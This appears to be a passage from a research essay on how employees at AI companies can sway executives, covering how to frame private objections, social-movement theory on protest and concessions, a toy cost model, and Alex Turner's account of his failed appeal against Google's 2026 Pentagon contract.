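An invented case shows how much the framing can change. An AI company plans to release a new model on 17 April. Its published safety policy promises outside testers four weeks with every major model, and they received this one on 8 April. They have already found that it writes convincing scripts for defrauding elderly people. A researcher on the staff wants the release to wait until 6 May, when the four weeks are up, and writes privately to the chief executive. Here is the objection as a moral protest:

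> We are about to give criminals a tool for emptying old people's bank accounts, and everybody working on this release knows it. I don't understand how any of us can go along with it.

Based on the research, this version has a modest chance of working at best. Moral language sometimes helps by itself, and an executive who shares the researcher's feelings might act on the note. But the note accuses the reader, and a threat to someone's image can make them defensive even without an audience. The researcher also shows anger, which Ashford and Detert advise people to control, and doesn't say what they want, so an executive could reply with sincere concern and change nothing.

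The same researcher could write about business risk:

> If we release on the 17th, I think we will be in a news story about fraud by the summer. This happened to a competitor last year, and it lost two banking customers and spent months answering regulators. Waiting until 6 May would do us much less harm.

Wang's participants would recognise this as the sort of message that gets a meeting. It has a cautionary tale, a regulator and a customer. It also invites the executive to weigh the cost of a delay against the risk of a scandal. Suppose the delay would cost $20 million in sales, and the researcher estimates a 5 per cent chance of a scandal costing $200 million. The expected loss from releasing on time is then $10 million, so the company should release. The executive may also think that 5 per cent is too high, or that the scandal could happen after a May release anyway. Because the researcher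 argued from money, they have little left to say if releasing on time looks more profitable.

The third version appeals to what the company has published:

> Our safety policy promises outside testers four weeks with each major model. By the 17th they will have had nine days with this one, and they have already found that it writes fraud scripts aimed at old people. We made that promise to protect the people who use our models. Can we move the release to 6 May? If we can't, I think we have to say publicly that we are changing the policy.

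Mayer and colleagues' findings favour this appeal. It makes a moral claim in the company's own terms, and the executive can foresee the guilt of breaking a promise, perhaps one that he or she signed. It also asks for something definite and lets the executive agree with dignity, because moving the date keeps the company's word and doesn't have to look like losing an argument to an employee. The researcher could add the competitor's story and the cost of the delay without weakening the main point.

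The appeal is only as strong as the commitment. A commitment to four weeks of testing is hard to argue with, but if the company promised only to develop AI responsibly, the executive can answer that nine days of testing is responsible. A company can also rewrite the commitment, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons. And some executives regard such documents as marketing. They won't feel guilty about breaking a commitment, but they may worry that someone will notice, which makes it a question of business risk again.

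### When executives already know

Issue selling works best when executives haven't thought about a problem, would care if they did, and could easily fix it. The advocates Wang and colleagues interviewed had learned to look for such openings. One got a change adopted by attaching it to a move to new hardware that was happening anyway. Another tried to change a project's direction instead of telling colleagues to halt it: "We try to be a steering wheel." That person admitted that this approach would never achieve the radical change one might want.

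Employees can use some of these openings without an executive. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) finds that AI ethics teams can do technical work if the product team is willing, but need support from leadership to introduce a new rule or process for the whole organisation. Employees therefore most need the chief executive for the decisions that cost the company most, such as turning down a customer or delaying a release.

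Issue selling tends to break down over cost. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of their 161 studies mentioned companies prioritizing other AI development over responsible AI. Many also described leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Ten of Wang's sixteen participants said that responsible AI ultimately came second to product usefulness and financial success. One of them gave a different reason for executives' reluctance, saying that agreeing once sets a precedent that people will hold them to.

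An issue can gain attention without gaining influence, as the recent boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) shows. Most of Wang's participants said the boom had made more people aware of the harms AI can do. One said it had mainly strengthened the urge to innovate, and that although more people saw why responsible AI mattered, the work had less power relative to the business. Issue selling is usually measured by whether an issue reaches executives' agendas, and by that measure this was a success.

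The Pentagon contracts of 2026 were on every executive agenda too. Nobody at Google had to persuade the chief executive that military use of Gemini was a strategic question. Alex Turner proposed a framework that, by his account, nobody evaluated, which suggests that even a carefully packaged alternative can go unread when executives regard the main decision as settled. Better framing or a better-timed meeting might have got the framework read, but it would not have reduced what Google stood to lose by refusing the Pentagon.

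An employee in that position needs some way to change the consequences of the decision, and the literature on issue selling contains little about how to do that. Deng and colleagues note proposals for giving practitioners ways to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but say nobody has worked out how to support them. Wang and colleagues regard collective action as a critical source of power, but left it out of their analysis because none of their sixteen participants mentioned it.

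## How collective protest changes the calculation

A better memo is unlikely to change the mind of an executive who knows the objections and has decided to go ahead anyway. Protest can still change that decision because it increases the losses from going ahead. The political scientist Joseph Luders argues in *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (2010) that the targets of social movements decide whether to give in to demands by comparing two losses. The disruption cost is what a target loses by carrying on despite protest. The concession cost is what it loses by giving in, which for a company includes its executives' loss of face.

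Luders drew his cases from the American civil rights movement. In 1960, protesters sat down at the segregated lunch counter of the Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and regular customers stayed away. One Woolworth's manager reported that the protests had cost the store about $200,000 and halved its profit for the year. Managers had learned nothing new about segregation, but it had become expensive to keep, and Woolworth's and other shops eventually agreed to integrate.

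Luders predicts four responses, depending on which costs are high. *Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Erin-Beth Turner and Gianluca De Fazio, sets them out roughly as follows.

| | Giving in is cheap | Giving in is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Protest does little damage** | The target follows local custom | The target resists |
| **Protest does a lot of damage** | The target concedes | The target swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

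Refusing the Pentagon is expensive, so the theory predicts that an AI company will resist mild protests against a military contract. If the protests do serious damage, it predicts that the company will waver, perhaps publishing a statement of principles one week and dismissing an organiser the next. The company is expected to meet all the protesters' demands only when doing so is cheap.

A movement usually has several demands, and Luders insists on estimating the costs of each separately. Turner and De Fazio apply this to Northern Ireland, where the civil rights movement of 1968 wanted, among other things, fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. In October, television cameras filmed police beating marchers in Derry, and the British government pressed the Unionist government in Belfast for reform. In November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, released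 a plan that promised fairer housing and an ombudsman for complaints, but not a vote for every adult. The plan divided the movement, as moderates called a truce while a radical student group planned another march. An AI company that offers its staff an ethics board instead of cancelling a contract may divide them in the same way.

### Where the disruption comes from

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: the ability to make disagreement costly for the other side while bearing its cost oneself. Belfield argued that AI staff had a good deal of it because their companies' products needed constant upkeep, replacements were hard to find, and a laboratory couldn't carry on with a skeleton crew. An afternoon's walkout does little immediate harm, since the models keep running. It worries management mainly as a sign of what could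 follow, such as a late release or the team breaking up.

Protest also shows employees how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose 120 of a laboratory's 400 researchers dislike a weapons contract enough to sign a letter, but few want to be among the first. Ten will sign regardless. Another 30 will sign once they see ten names, and the remaining 80 once they see 40, so the letter reaches 120 names. If two of the first ten are on holiday, the letter stops at eight, and employees conclude that few of their colleagues object, although opinion is the same in both cases.

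A short list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that staff are content, particularly if the company has closed the forums where the first ten signers would have found one another. A long list can increase the risk of disruption even if the chief executive never reads it, because 120 people now know that they would not be alone if they refused the work.

People outside the company also matter. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), the management professor Brayden King distinguishes market disruption, which interferes with a company's ability to get or use resources such as revenue, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through third parties, usually the press. He found that continued press attention led to more market disruption, and that market disruption slightly increased later coverage.

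*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) describes tech workers claiming a say over AI on the grounds that the systems govern their own work, that workers should control what they make, and that they know the systems at close hand. This knowledge gives employees an advantage over outside campaigners. A reporter, customer or regulator has more reason to believe that a product is unsafe when the warning comes from someone who built it.

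A threat to leave is also more convincing when employees make it together. A company can replace one researcher, but when a whole team goes, nobody is left to explain the work to their replacements. Each member has less to fear if the others are leaving too, and a rival can hire them as a team. Belfield opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet", because there weren't enough of them to go around.

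### Why a signature is a weak signal

An executive who receives a letter wants to know how many of the signers would do more than sign. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom would resign over a contract. All 100 sign, and so do 270 of the other 900, because they agree with the letter or their friends have signed. The executive sees 370 names, but only about 27 per cent of those people would resign.

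The organisers then call a walkout, which costs a day's pay and which managers will notice. The same 100 people who would leave turn out, but only 90 of the others do. The walkout draws about half as many people as the list did, but the executive learns more from it because about 53 per cent of them would leave. Economists call this costly signalling. An action reveals people's intentions to the extent that people without those intentions wouldn't take it.

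An employee who resigns proves that they were willing to leave, but they can no longer use the threat of leaving to change the decision. After that, only the chance that others will follow puts pressure on the executive. A group that announces it will resign on a certain date unless the decision changes should therefore have more influence than the same people leaving one by one, because the executive can still avoid losing them. A stoppage has a similar advantage, since the staff can end it or repeat it.

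Two campaigns that Belfield describes partly illustrate the difference. A 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons eventually gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. The wider campaign put the subject firmly on the international agenda but did not win a ban. In April 2018, 50 people pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was working on such weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on them. The 50 had specified what they would withhold and from whom. But the comparison makes their boycott look more effective than it may have been, because a university can give an assurance far more easily than governments can agree on a treaty, and KAIST may never have meant to build the weapons.

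There is little evidence on how many AI staff would really leave. Belfield cites a small survey of British tech workers, published in 2019, which suggested that 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers. Even if the 16 per cent figure was right at the time, it describes people who could easily find another job.

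### What companies have given in to

Most of the data on protest and companies comes from campaigns by outsiders. King did one of the larger studies with the sociologist Sarah Soule, and his 2011 article builds on it. They collected 342 protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990, all against publicly traded American companies. They used 239 days of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared this with how the shares moved from 20 days before the protest to five days after it.

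On average, the shares did about 1 per cent worse than expected. When King and Soule left out cases where another important event, such as an acquisition, happened to the company in the same weeks, the shortfall was 0.4 per cent. That is a small percentage, but it would be $400 million for a company worth $100 billion.

Labour protests were associated with share-price falls about 4 percentage points larger than those for protests about other issues, and consumer protests with falls about 5.5 points larger. The number of protesters, the number of organisations behind them and the presence of a boycott made no reliable difference. Each additional paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a point. Share prices fell less at companies that had been in the news a lot during the previous year. King and Soule's explanation is that investors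 treat a protest as information, and worry when it suggests trouble with people the company depends on.

It isn't clear what this implies for staff who object to a military contract. The company depends on them, but their complaint is moral rather than financial. The evidence also suggests that Google and Microsoft should be protected by their constant news coverage.

A company's share price can fall without the company making a concession. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined which boycotted companies concede. King later wrote that they were most likely to do so when the boycott got a lot of press attention, and that attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. The boycotts took place between 1990 and 2005. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), his data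 covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

One of the successes was a 2001 boycott of Toyota, which Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which was a small concession, and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. A success rate of a quarter is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King counted only those covered by at least one of five national newspapers.

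King doesn't think boycotts usually work by reducing sales. Many people who denounce a company keep buying from it, and others were never its customers. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research in 2017, he says the best predictor of success is how much media attention a boycott gets, which matters more than how many people sign a petition. In 2011 he thought a company with a high reputation was better off conceding early, before coverage built up. By 2017 boycotts were so common that he thought companies might do better to wait until the press moved on.

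Banerjee and Case (2020), in *The Leverage of Protest*, reach a different conclusion about the press. They analysed protests against large American corporations from 2005 to 2009 and tested whether protesters gained leverage by hurting shareholder value, attracting bad press or damaging the company's reputation. Only hurting shareholder value helped them win concessions. If they are right, employees who want to change a decision should put more effort into credible threats to stop work or leave, and less into finding a reporter.

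The findings may differ partly because King studied boycotts, while Banerjee and Case studied protests in a later and shorter period. The two kinds of disruption also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one moved the executive. Both findings suggest that a petition is less likely to succeed if no newspaper reports it and it doesn't threaten to disrupt anyone's work.

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, compiled more than 600 actions that outside groups in the United States took over environmental issues between 1971 and 2003. They argue that a demand's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of the group, the request and the company, so the same group may succeed with one request and fail with another. Similarly, Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that companies have responded better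 to groups with more money and to requests on issues that the public seems to regard as legitimate. Companies are also more likely to respond well when a group targets several of them at once.

Protest that targets several companies may work because each company loses less by agreeing to limits that its competitors also accept. If Google alone insists on limits to military use, the Pentagon can buy from Microsoft. In 2026 the Pentagon got eight companies to accept its terms, which made it much harder for staff to win the same limits at every large AI company.

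Companies can also respond without conceding. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered offensive. After two months, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring support for "traditional American values on television". *Keeping Up Appearances*, which King co-wrote, is about companies that increase their socially responsible activity in response to activism. If a company announces a new ethics programme after a protest, employees should check whether the contract they protested against has changed.

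Employees who own shares can also put pressure on executives through shareholder votes. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors seeing more risk in the company. Executives may find investors' concerns harder to ignore than a week of bad press.

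### Counting protests by tech workers

The Collective Action in Tech archive, which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan analyse, is the best count of collective action by tech workers. They searched news archives for terms such as "petition", "strike" and "open letter" near terms such as "employee", and added cases from organisers, reporters and the public. The archive includes actions that involved at least two current or recent tech workers, concerned an issue of interest beyond the company, and reached people outside the group taking part. An action visible only to colleagues counts if a news publication reported it.

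The archive has more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, of which 25 directly involved AI. Ten of the 25 were protests against specific corporate contracts. Others had little to do with what engineers are asked to build. In one, British Uber drivers brought more than a thousand individual cases to a Dutch court over the algorithm they said had fired them.

These figures count protests, so they don't give a success rate. They also overrepresent a few companies. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Lyft, Microsoft and Uber account for 58 per cent of all the actions, and 72 per cent took place in the United States, in Canada or online. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan attribute some of this to press coverage and to searching only in English.

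The archive also overrepresents hard cases. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, workers turn to collective action when they disagree with management about a harm or its remedy, so cases settled through internal channels don't appear in the archive.

Belfield wrote near the end of this period and was fairly optimistic after recent successes such as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. He attributed these successes to AI staff's strong shared culture and to high demand for a small supply of workers. He expected many of the conditions that favoured staff to continue, but doubted whether the scarcity and the cohesion would last.

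These doubts now look more justified than the optimism. Belfield suggested that employees acted as a veto player, meaning the American military could not draw AI companies into weapons work unless the government, managers and staff all agreed. In 2026, Google kept its Pentagon deal even though hundreds of its employees objected, so they no longer had a veto, if they ever did.

One likely reason is the kind of work involved. Maven needed engineers to build something for the military, so they could obstruct it by refusing. The 2026 agreement gave the military access to Gemini, which already existed, and selling a finished product takes far fewer willing people than building a new one. Belfield had anticipated something like this when he warned that staff would lose bargaining power if companies moved from research towards implementation.

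The 2026 letter also drew fewer signatures, about a thousand compared with the 3,000 Belfield counts on the Maven letter. Fear of layoffs and the closing of internal forums may explain much of the difference, so the drop doesn't show that fewer people objected. But a chief executive who sees a third as many names has less reason to worry, whatever the cause.

Belfield's point about consumers has held up better. He thought companies that sell to the public, such as Google, were more vulnerable to protest than companies with a few large clients, such as Palantir. The apology that followed the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT fits this, though an apology is a smaller concession than cancelling a contract.

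*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that workers deserve more attention as agents of change because states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, and governance alone cannot ensure responsible AI. It is a position paper, and it argues more convincingly that workers are needed than that they can win. A government that relies on AI companies may also be the customer whose demands the workers oppose, as happened in 2026.

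### A model with invented numbers

A simple model helps to show how persuasion and pressure combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real decision. Suppose that an executive reverses a decision when

I + K > G + F

Here, I is the value of new information, or how much the executive, after learning something new, thinks the company would save by dropping the plan. K is the disruption cost. G is what the executive had expected to gain by carrying on, and F is the loss of face from reversing. Luders calls the sum of G and F the concession cost.

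Let G be $50 million, the expected profit on a contract. Let F, the cost of reversing the decision, be $5 million if the executive reverses after a private conversation and $20 million in public, where reversing threatens the executive's image more. Assume each departing employee costs the company $1.5 million in hiring and lost work.

| Situation | I + K ($m) | G + F ($m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
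| New information worth $60m, raised privately | 60 | 55 | Reverses |
| The same information, raised publicly with no threat | 60 | 70 | Carries on |
| Nothing new, raised privately | 0 | 55 | Carries on |
| Nothing new, public protest, 46 credible departures | 69 | 70 | Carries on |
| Nothing new, public protest, 47 credible departures | 70.5 | 70 | Reverses |

An employee might know of a security flaw that would lead to $60 million in damages. Mentioning it privately saves the company money and does the executive very little harm. Announcing the same flaw in an open letter makes the executive want to defend the original decision, and in this example that is enough to keep the decision in place. An employee with no new information won't change the decision in private, however good the relationship, because the executive has already considered the moral objection and decided to live with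 it. In this example, that employee needs 46 colleagues to join a protest before the executive will change course.

The word "credible" matters in the last two rows because the executive has to guess how many people would really leave. In the earlier example, about 27 per cent of the letter's signers would have left, so an executive who guesses correctly will treat 174 signatures as roughly 47 departures. Participants in the walkout were more serious, so the executive would expect as many departures from 90 of them. If the executive thinks only one signer in 20 would leave, it takes 940 signatures to reach the same number.

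Going public also has a drawback for the protesters, because it raises F by $15 million, the value of ten departures. If 37 people could privately convince the executive that they would all leave, that would be enough, since their departures would cost $55.5 million. But they would have to find one another and agree in secret, which most groups can't do without a letter. Going public is worthwhile when it adds more than $15 million of pressure, for instance from customers who cancel.

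Information and pressure also add up. Suppose the new information is worth only $30 million. A private appeal fails, because $30 million is less than $55 million. In a public protest, the same information reduces the number of departures needed from 47 to 27. A protest letter that contains new information therefore needs fewer people behind it than one that only expresses disapproval.

The model leaves out precedent. An executive who gives in to one protest may expect more of them, and would count that as a cost of giving in. If the executive puts that cost at $10 million, the protesters need 54 departures instead of 47. Precedent matters less after a private appeal because few people learn that it worked.

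It also treats the decision as all or nothing. Executives can offer a review board, a clause in the contract or an apology, any of which may satisfy enough people to bring K below the threshold. After O'Neill's plan, the moderates in Northern Ireland called a truce without winning the vote. A company that can get 20 of the 47 to stay by promising a review can keep the contract.

Loss of face (F) can also become a reason to give in once most people agree that a decision was wrong. Some executives may welcome a protest. A chief executive who privately dislikes a contract can justify cancelling it by telling the customer or the board that half the research team would otherwise leave, which is more comfortable than admitting a change of heart.

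The most serious omission is executives' own beliefs. Turner and De Fazio criticise Luders for treating targets as rational calculators, and their main example is William Craig, the minister of home affairs in O'Neill's government. Craig faced rising disruption from the civil rights movement and opposing pressure from loyalists, so under Luders's theory he should have wavered. Instead he opposed the movement throughout, lost his cabinet post over it and was still opposing it years later. An AI executive who sincerely believes the military should have the best models might accept 47 departures, or 100, while one who believes the opposite might refuse the contract before anyone writes a letter.

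## Private appeals at AI companies: what is on record

The fullest public account of a private appeal at an AI company is Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, five weeks after he left. It gives Turner's side of the appeal, which failed. He says he limited the account to his own actions, public information and official communications, and he warns that readers can't verify how he characterises other people. Reporters have confirmed some of what he describes, but the executives he appealed to have said very little about it.

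### Turner's campaign

Turner originally wanted Google to stop working with the Department of Homeland Security, not to drop a Pentagon contract. After the department's officers shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the relevant parts of the department. According to Turner, the company had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He assumed that its executives had also learned how to handle sit-ins and strikes, and he doubted that they would care if 100 research engineers resigned. But AI laboratories depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought ten of those might be enough to move Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and then thought of one who might manage it alone.

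Jeff Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and one of the leaders of the Gemini project, publicly called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful". In 2018 he signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as did Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and DeepMind as an organisation.

On 9 February Turner messaged Dean and asked how he could help end the Homeland Security contracts. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied. Turner went back to Dean and offered to meet him anywhere at any time, and Dean agreed to a lunch some weeks later.

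Before the lunch, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. Turner's main concern became that Google would accept "all lawful use" unless somebody stopped it. On 26 February he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and the post drew more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google frowned on organising through large internal channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition to Dean. This seems to be the letter that newspapers said had more than 100 signatures. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* quotes its plea that Dean "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed the signers' red lines.

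Turner meant the petition to encourage Dean, who he thought already cared about the issue but might hesitate to act alone. He later regretted that its request for protection covered only Americans, which matched Anthropic's position but conceded everyone else's protection before any negotiation began.

Turner also appealed to people outside Google. When the ultimatum became news, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association, and its interim director announced a poll of the members. Neither the poll nor the statement appeared. For two months afterwards, Turner asked the director for private help, including introductions to decision-makers at Google, and got no reply.

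Turner's clearest success came on 9 March. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders to a lawsuit give the court their views) in support of Anthropic. Turner, encouraged by one of the organisers, asked Dean to sign it, and Dean did. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 30 signers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind signers. He also sent Google's lawyers several memos urging the company to file its own brief. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

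Dean's signature may have affected the negotiations more than anything Turner said to Google's management. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because they remembered Maven, and the signatures added to their fear that Google might back out again. This is unusually good evidence that a campaign had an effect, because it comes from the customer's side. But the private request had this effect by producing a public act, and the officials' hesitation ended within weeks.

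### The lunch, the framework and the signing

Turner prepared for lunch with Dean on 17 March as if Dean might be willing to give Pichai an ultimatum. Several senior employees had signalled that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. Turner still wanted the plan to depend on Dean alone. If several people threatened to leave together, he reasoned, Pichai could offer the most senior of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and the rest would no longer know who was serious. This weakens the argument that joint threats are more convincing, because although a larger group can do more damage by leaving, it also gives the executive more people to buy off.

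Turner expected Pichai to ask Dean what it would take to keep him, and thought a vague answer would produce a contract that only looked better. So he took vacation days to write a 25-page answer, the "Red Line and Oversight Framework". It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. It also created a review body to advise on government contracts, with members chosen by the chief scientist, who was Dean.

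Turner tried to make the proposal hard to evade and easy to accept. The review body would give its advice privately, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any cases where management overrode it. Management could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Google Cloud, which stood to lose sales, would hold two of the seven seats, and no review could delay a deal by more than ten days. He also included provisions he was ready to give up in negotiation, such as a right to take disputes to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. A legal expert on the military use of AI told him the proposal was "actually pretty good".

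Turner proposed over lunch that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April, after trying for a week to reach Hassabis through managers, Turner messaged him directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the framework. They didn't answer Turner's first message. When he reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said he wouldn't hear back for months.

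Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept its terms, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He asked the policy staff to tell him even if they had decided Hassabis shouldn't look at the framework again. They did not reply. The weekend before the signing, he added his name to the open letter against classified work and asked Dean whether there was anything he could do informally. Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 p.m.

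In the contract, Google accepted that it had no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Turner found that he could no longer do his job and left on 9 June without another job lined up. When he published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. More people left later. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes an October BBC report on several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were leaving.

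### What Google, Dean and Hassabis have said

None of the three appears to have answered Turner's account in public. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through a software interface. The nearest thing to an internal announcement was a routine newsletter from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, on the day of the signing. According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Walker expressed support for "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI" but did not mention the deal.

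In February, before the signing, Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", the part of the US constitution that limits searches. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) calls him the most vocal executive on the issue. He said nothing about the signing immediately afterwards. Transformer noted that after it became news, he and Pichai posted about the twentieth anniversary of Google Translate.

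In August Dean left to found a company with three colleagues. Turner quotes Dean telling a reporter that the four wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and that Pichai had tried over multiple meetings to keep them. Turner praises Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon deal.

Before Turner wrote to him, Hassabis told a DeepMind staff meeting in January that he was comfortable with Google's national security work and that supporting elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity made sense. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, adds that Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice-president, told the same meeting that the company was "leaning more" into such work. Hassabis's defence of helping democracies is a real argument that doesn't depend on cowardice or greed. Turner answers that Google could help democracies and still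 decline particular uses.

These remarks also make the assurances that staff received harder to understand. Turner says that throughout March senior managers told him not to worry, because Google's leaders would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer much the same, but the researcher is anonymous and could be Turner, so this may not be independent confirmation.

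### Where the appeal broke down

Turner got much further than most research scientists would. He had lunch with Dean, the chief scientist, and a reply from Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, but neither had the final say over a contract that Google Cloud wanted and Pichai could approve. Dean had influence with Pichai but could choose whether to use it. Each person Turner approached could also refer him to someone else instead of refusing him. Dean suggested three executives, Hassabis named two policy officials, and one of those officials passed him to junior staff. These were reasonable responses to an employee with a long document, but together they used up most of the time he had.

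The assurances also did harm. A manager who tells staff that the company won't sign gives up nothing and makes no enforceable promise, but staff who believe it have no reason to organise until the contract exists, when reversing it would mean breaking an agreement with the Pentagon. Turner didn't believe it, and circulated a memo arguing that Google would give in, citing its many government contracts, its antitrust cases and its record of complying when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, he persuaded none of the senior people who read it. He might have learned more by asking them what they would do if they were wrong, since a manager who is prepared to say "I would resign" has made a commitment of sorts.

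Nobody seems to have told Pichai what he would lose by signing. Turner had decided that Google wouldn't mind losing him, so the threat had to come from Dean. Turner guesses that Dean never made one, because he thinks a threat from Dean would have produced at least one binding limit in the contract. This inference is weak, because Pichai may have heard such a threat and doubted it, or the Pentagon may have refused every limit he proposed.

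Later events suggest that Dean did have leverage. Pichai tried to keep him in August, which shows that Google valued him. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 per cent on the news that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of DeepMind, which Fortune (2026) reported alongside Dean's exit. King and Soule's research on protests suggests that shareholders react when a company seems to have trouble with people it depends on, and this looks like a strong example.

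But Google also had a lot to lose by refusing. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million each, a small sum for Google. It had far more at stake in its other government business and its antitrust cases, and Anthropic's recent blacklisting was a warning. In the previous section's model, most of the concession cost lay outside the contract. Turner hoped Pichai would fear for Gemini more than he feared retaliation from the administration. No one outside Google can say whether Pichai compared the two risks.

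The framework could not reduce that cost much either. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected its terms, and says that Google could then have walked away. His intended compromise was therefore, in practice, a request to give up the contract. An executive who saw this had a reason not to read the document, since reading it would have led to an awkward conversation with either Turner or the Pentagon.

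Finally, nobody had a duty to reply. Hassabis asked for an evaluation, and when it didn't arrive, Turner had no office to complain to and no deadline to cite. The review body in his framework was meant to fill this gap. It could not have forced Pichai to refuse the contract, but staff would have learned that he had overruled it. Google has had trouble keeping such bodies going. According to a 2025 column in Business Standard, it dissolved a controversial AI ethics board in 2019 and fired two of its most prominent AI ethics leaders a year later.

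### Were senior people saving their influence?

Turner considers a defense of the people who disappointed him. The argument is that influence is limited, so a sensible person doesn't use it on a lost cause, and that someone who fights every contract soon loses influence with the chief executive and may need it later for something worse. Turner accepts that this can justify avoiding a public statement that would use up influence, but not that it explains why people refused him help that would have used up none. His example is the private introduction he never got from Russell's association.

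Making an introduction is a small favor, though it means vouching for the person introduced and, to some extent, for the cause. Turner's better argument is about timing. He thinks this may have been the clearest red line the Gemini project will ever face, and asks when senior people would use their influence if not then. His point is stronger now, because a little over three months after the signing, Dean had left Google and Hassabis had handed over DeepMind's daily operations. Neither may have foreseen this in April, but influence inside a company depends on the job, so an executive who saves it for later can easily lose the chance to use it.

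Turner also allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. An early draft of the contract would show whether it did. Without one, the only evidence is the final text, whose limits on surveillance and weapons are not binding. Turner thinks those terms were close to the worst he had imagined. This suggests that private influence achieved little on the point that mattered most to Turner, though someone may have tried.

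### The bargain DeepMind's founders made

DeepMind's founders once used private negotiation with much more success. In 2014, when Google wanted to buy the company, they could refuse to sell. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the acquisition agreement, no DeepMind technology would be "used for military or intelligence purposes". Press reports at the time said that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members.

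Hassabis later also asked to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, so that Google's need for profit would not control the most powerful systems DeepMind might build. Pichai refused, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations after years of talks. The founders had already sold the company, so although they could threaten to resign, Google would have kept DeepMind and probably most of its staff.

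Hassabis told his biographer that this taught him it was better to build real trust with Google's leaders and have a seat "at the table" when a safety issue arose. He had at first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it wouldn't depend on anyone's good faith. He had come to doubt that a governance board would act well in a real crisis. The OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Sam Altman gives that view some support.

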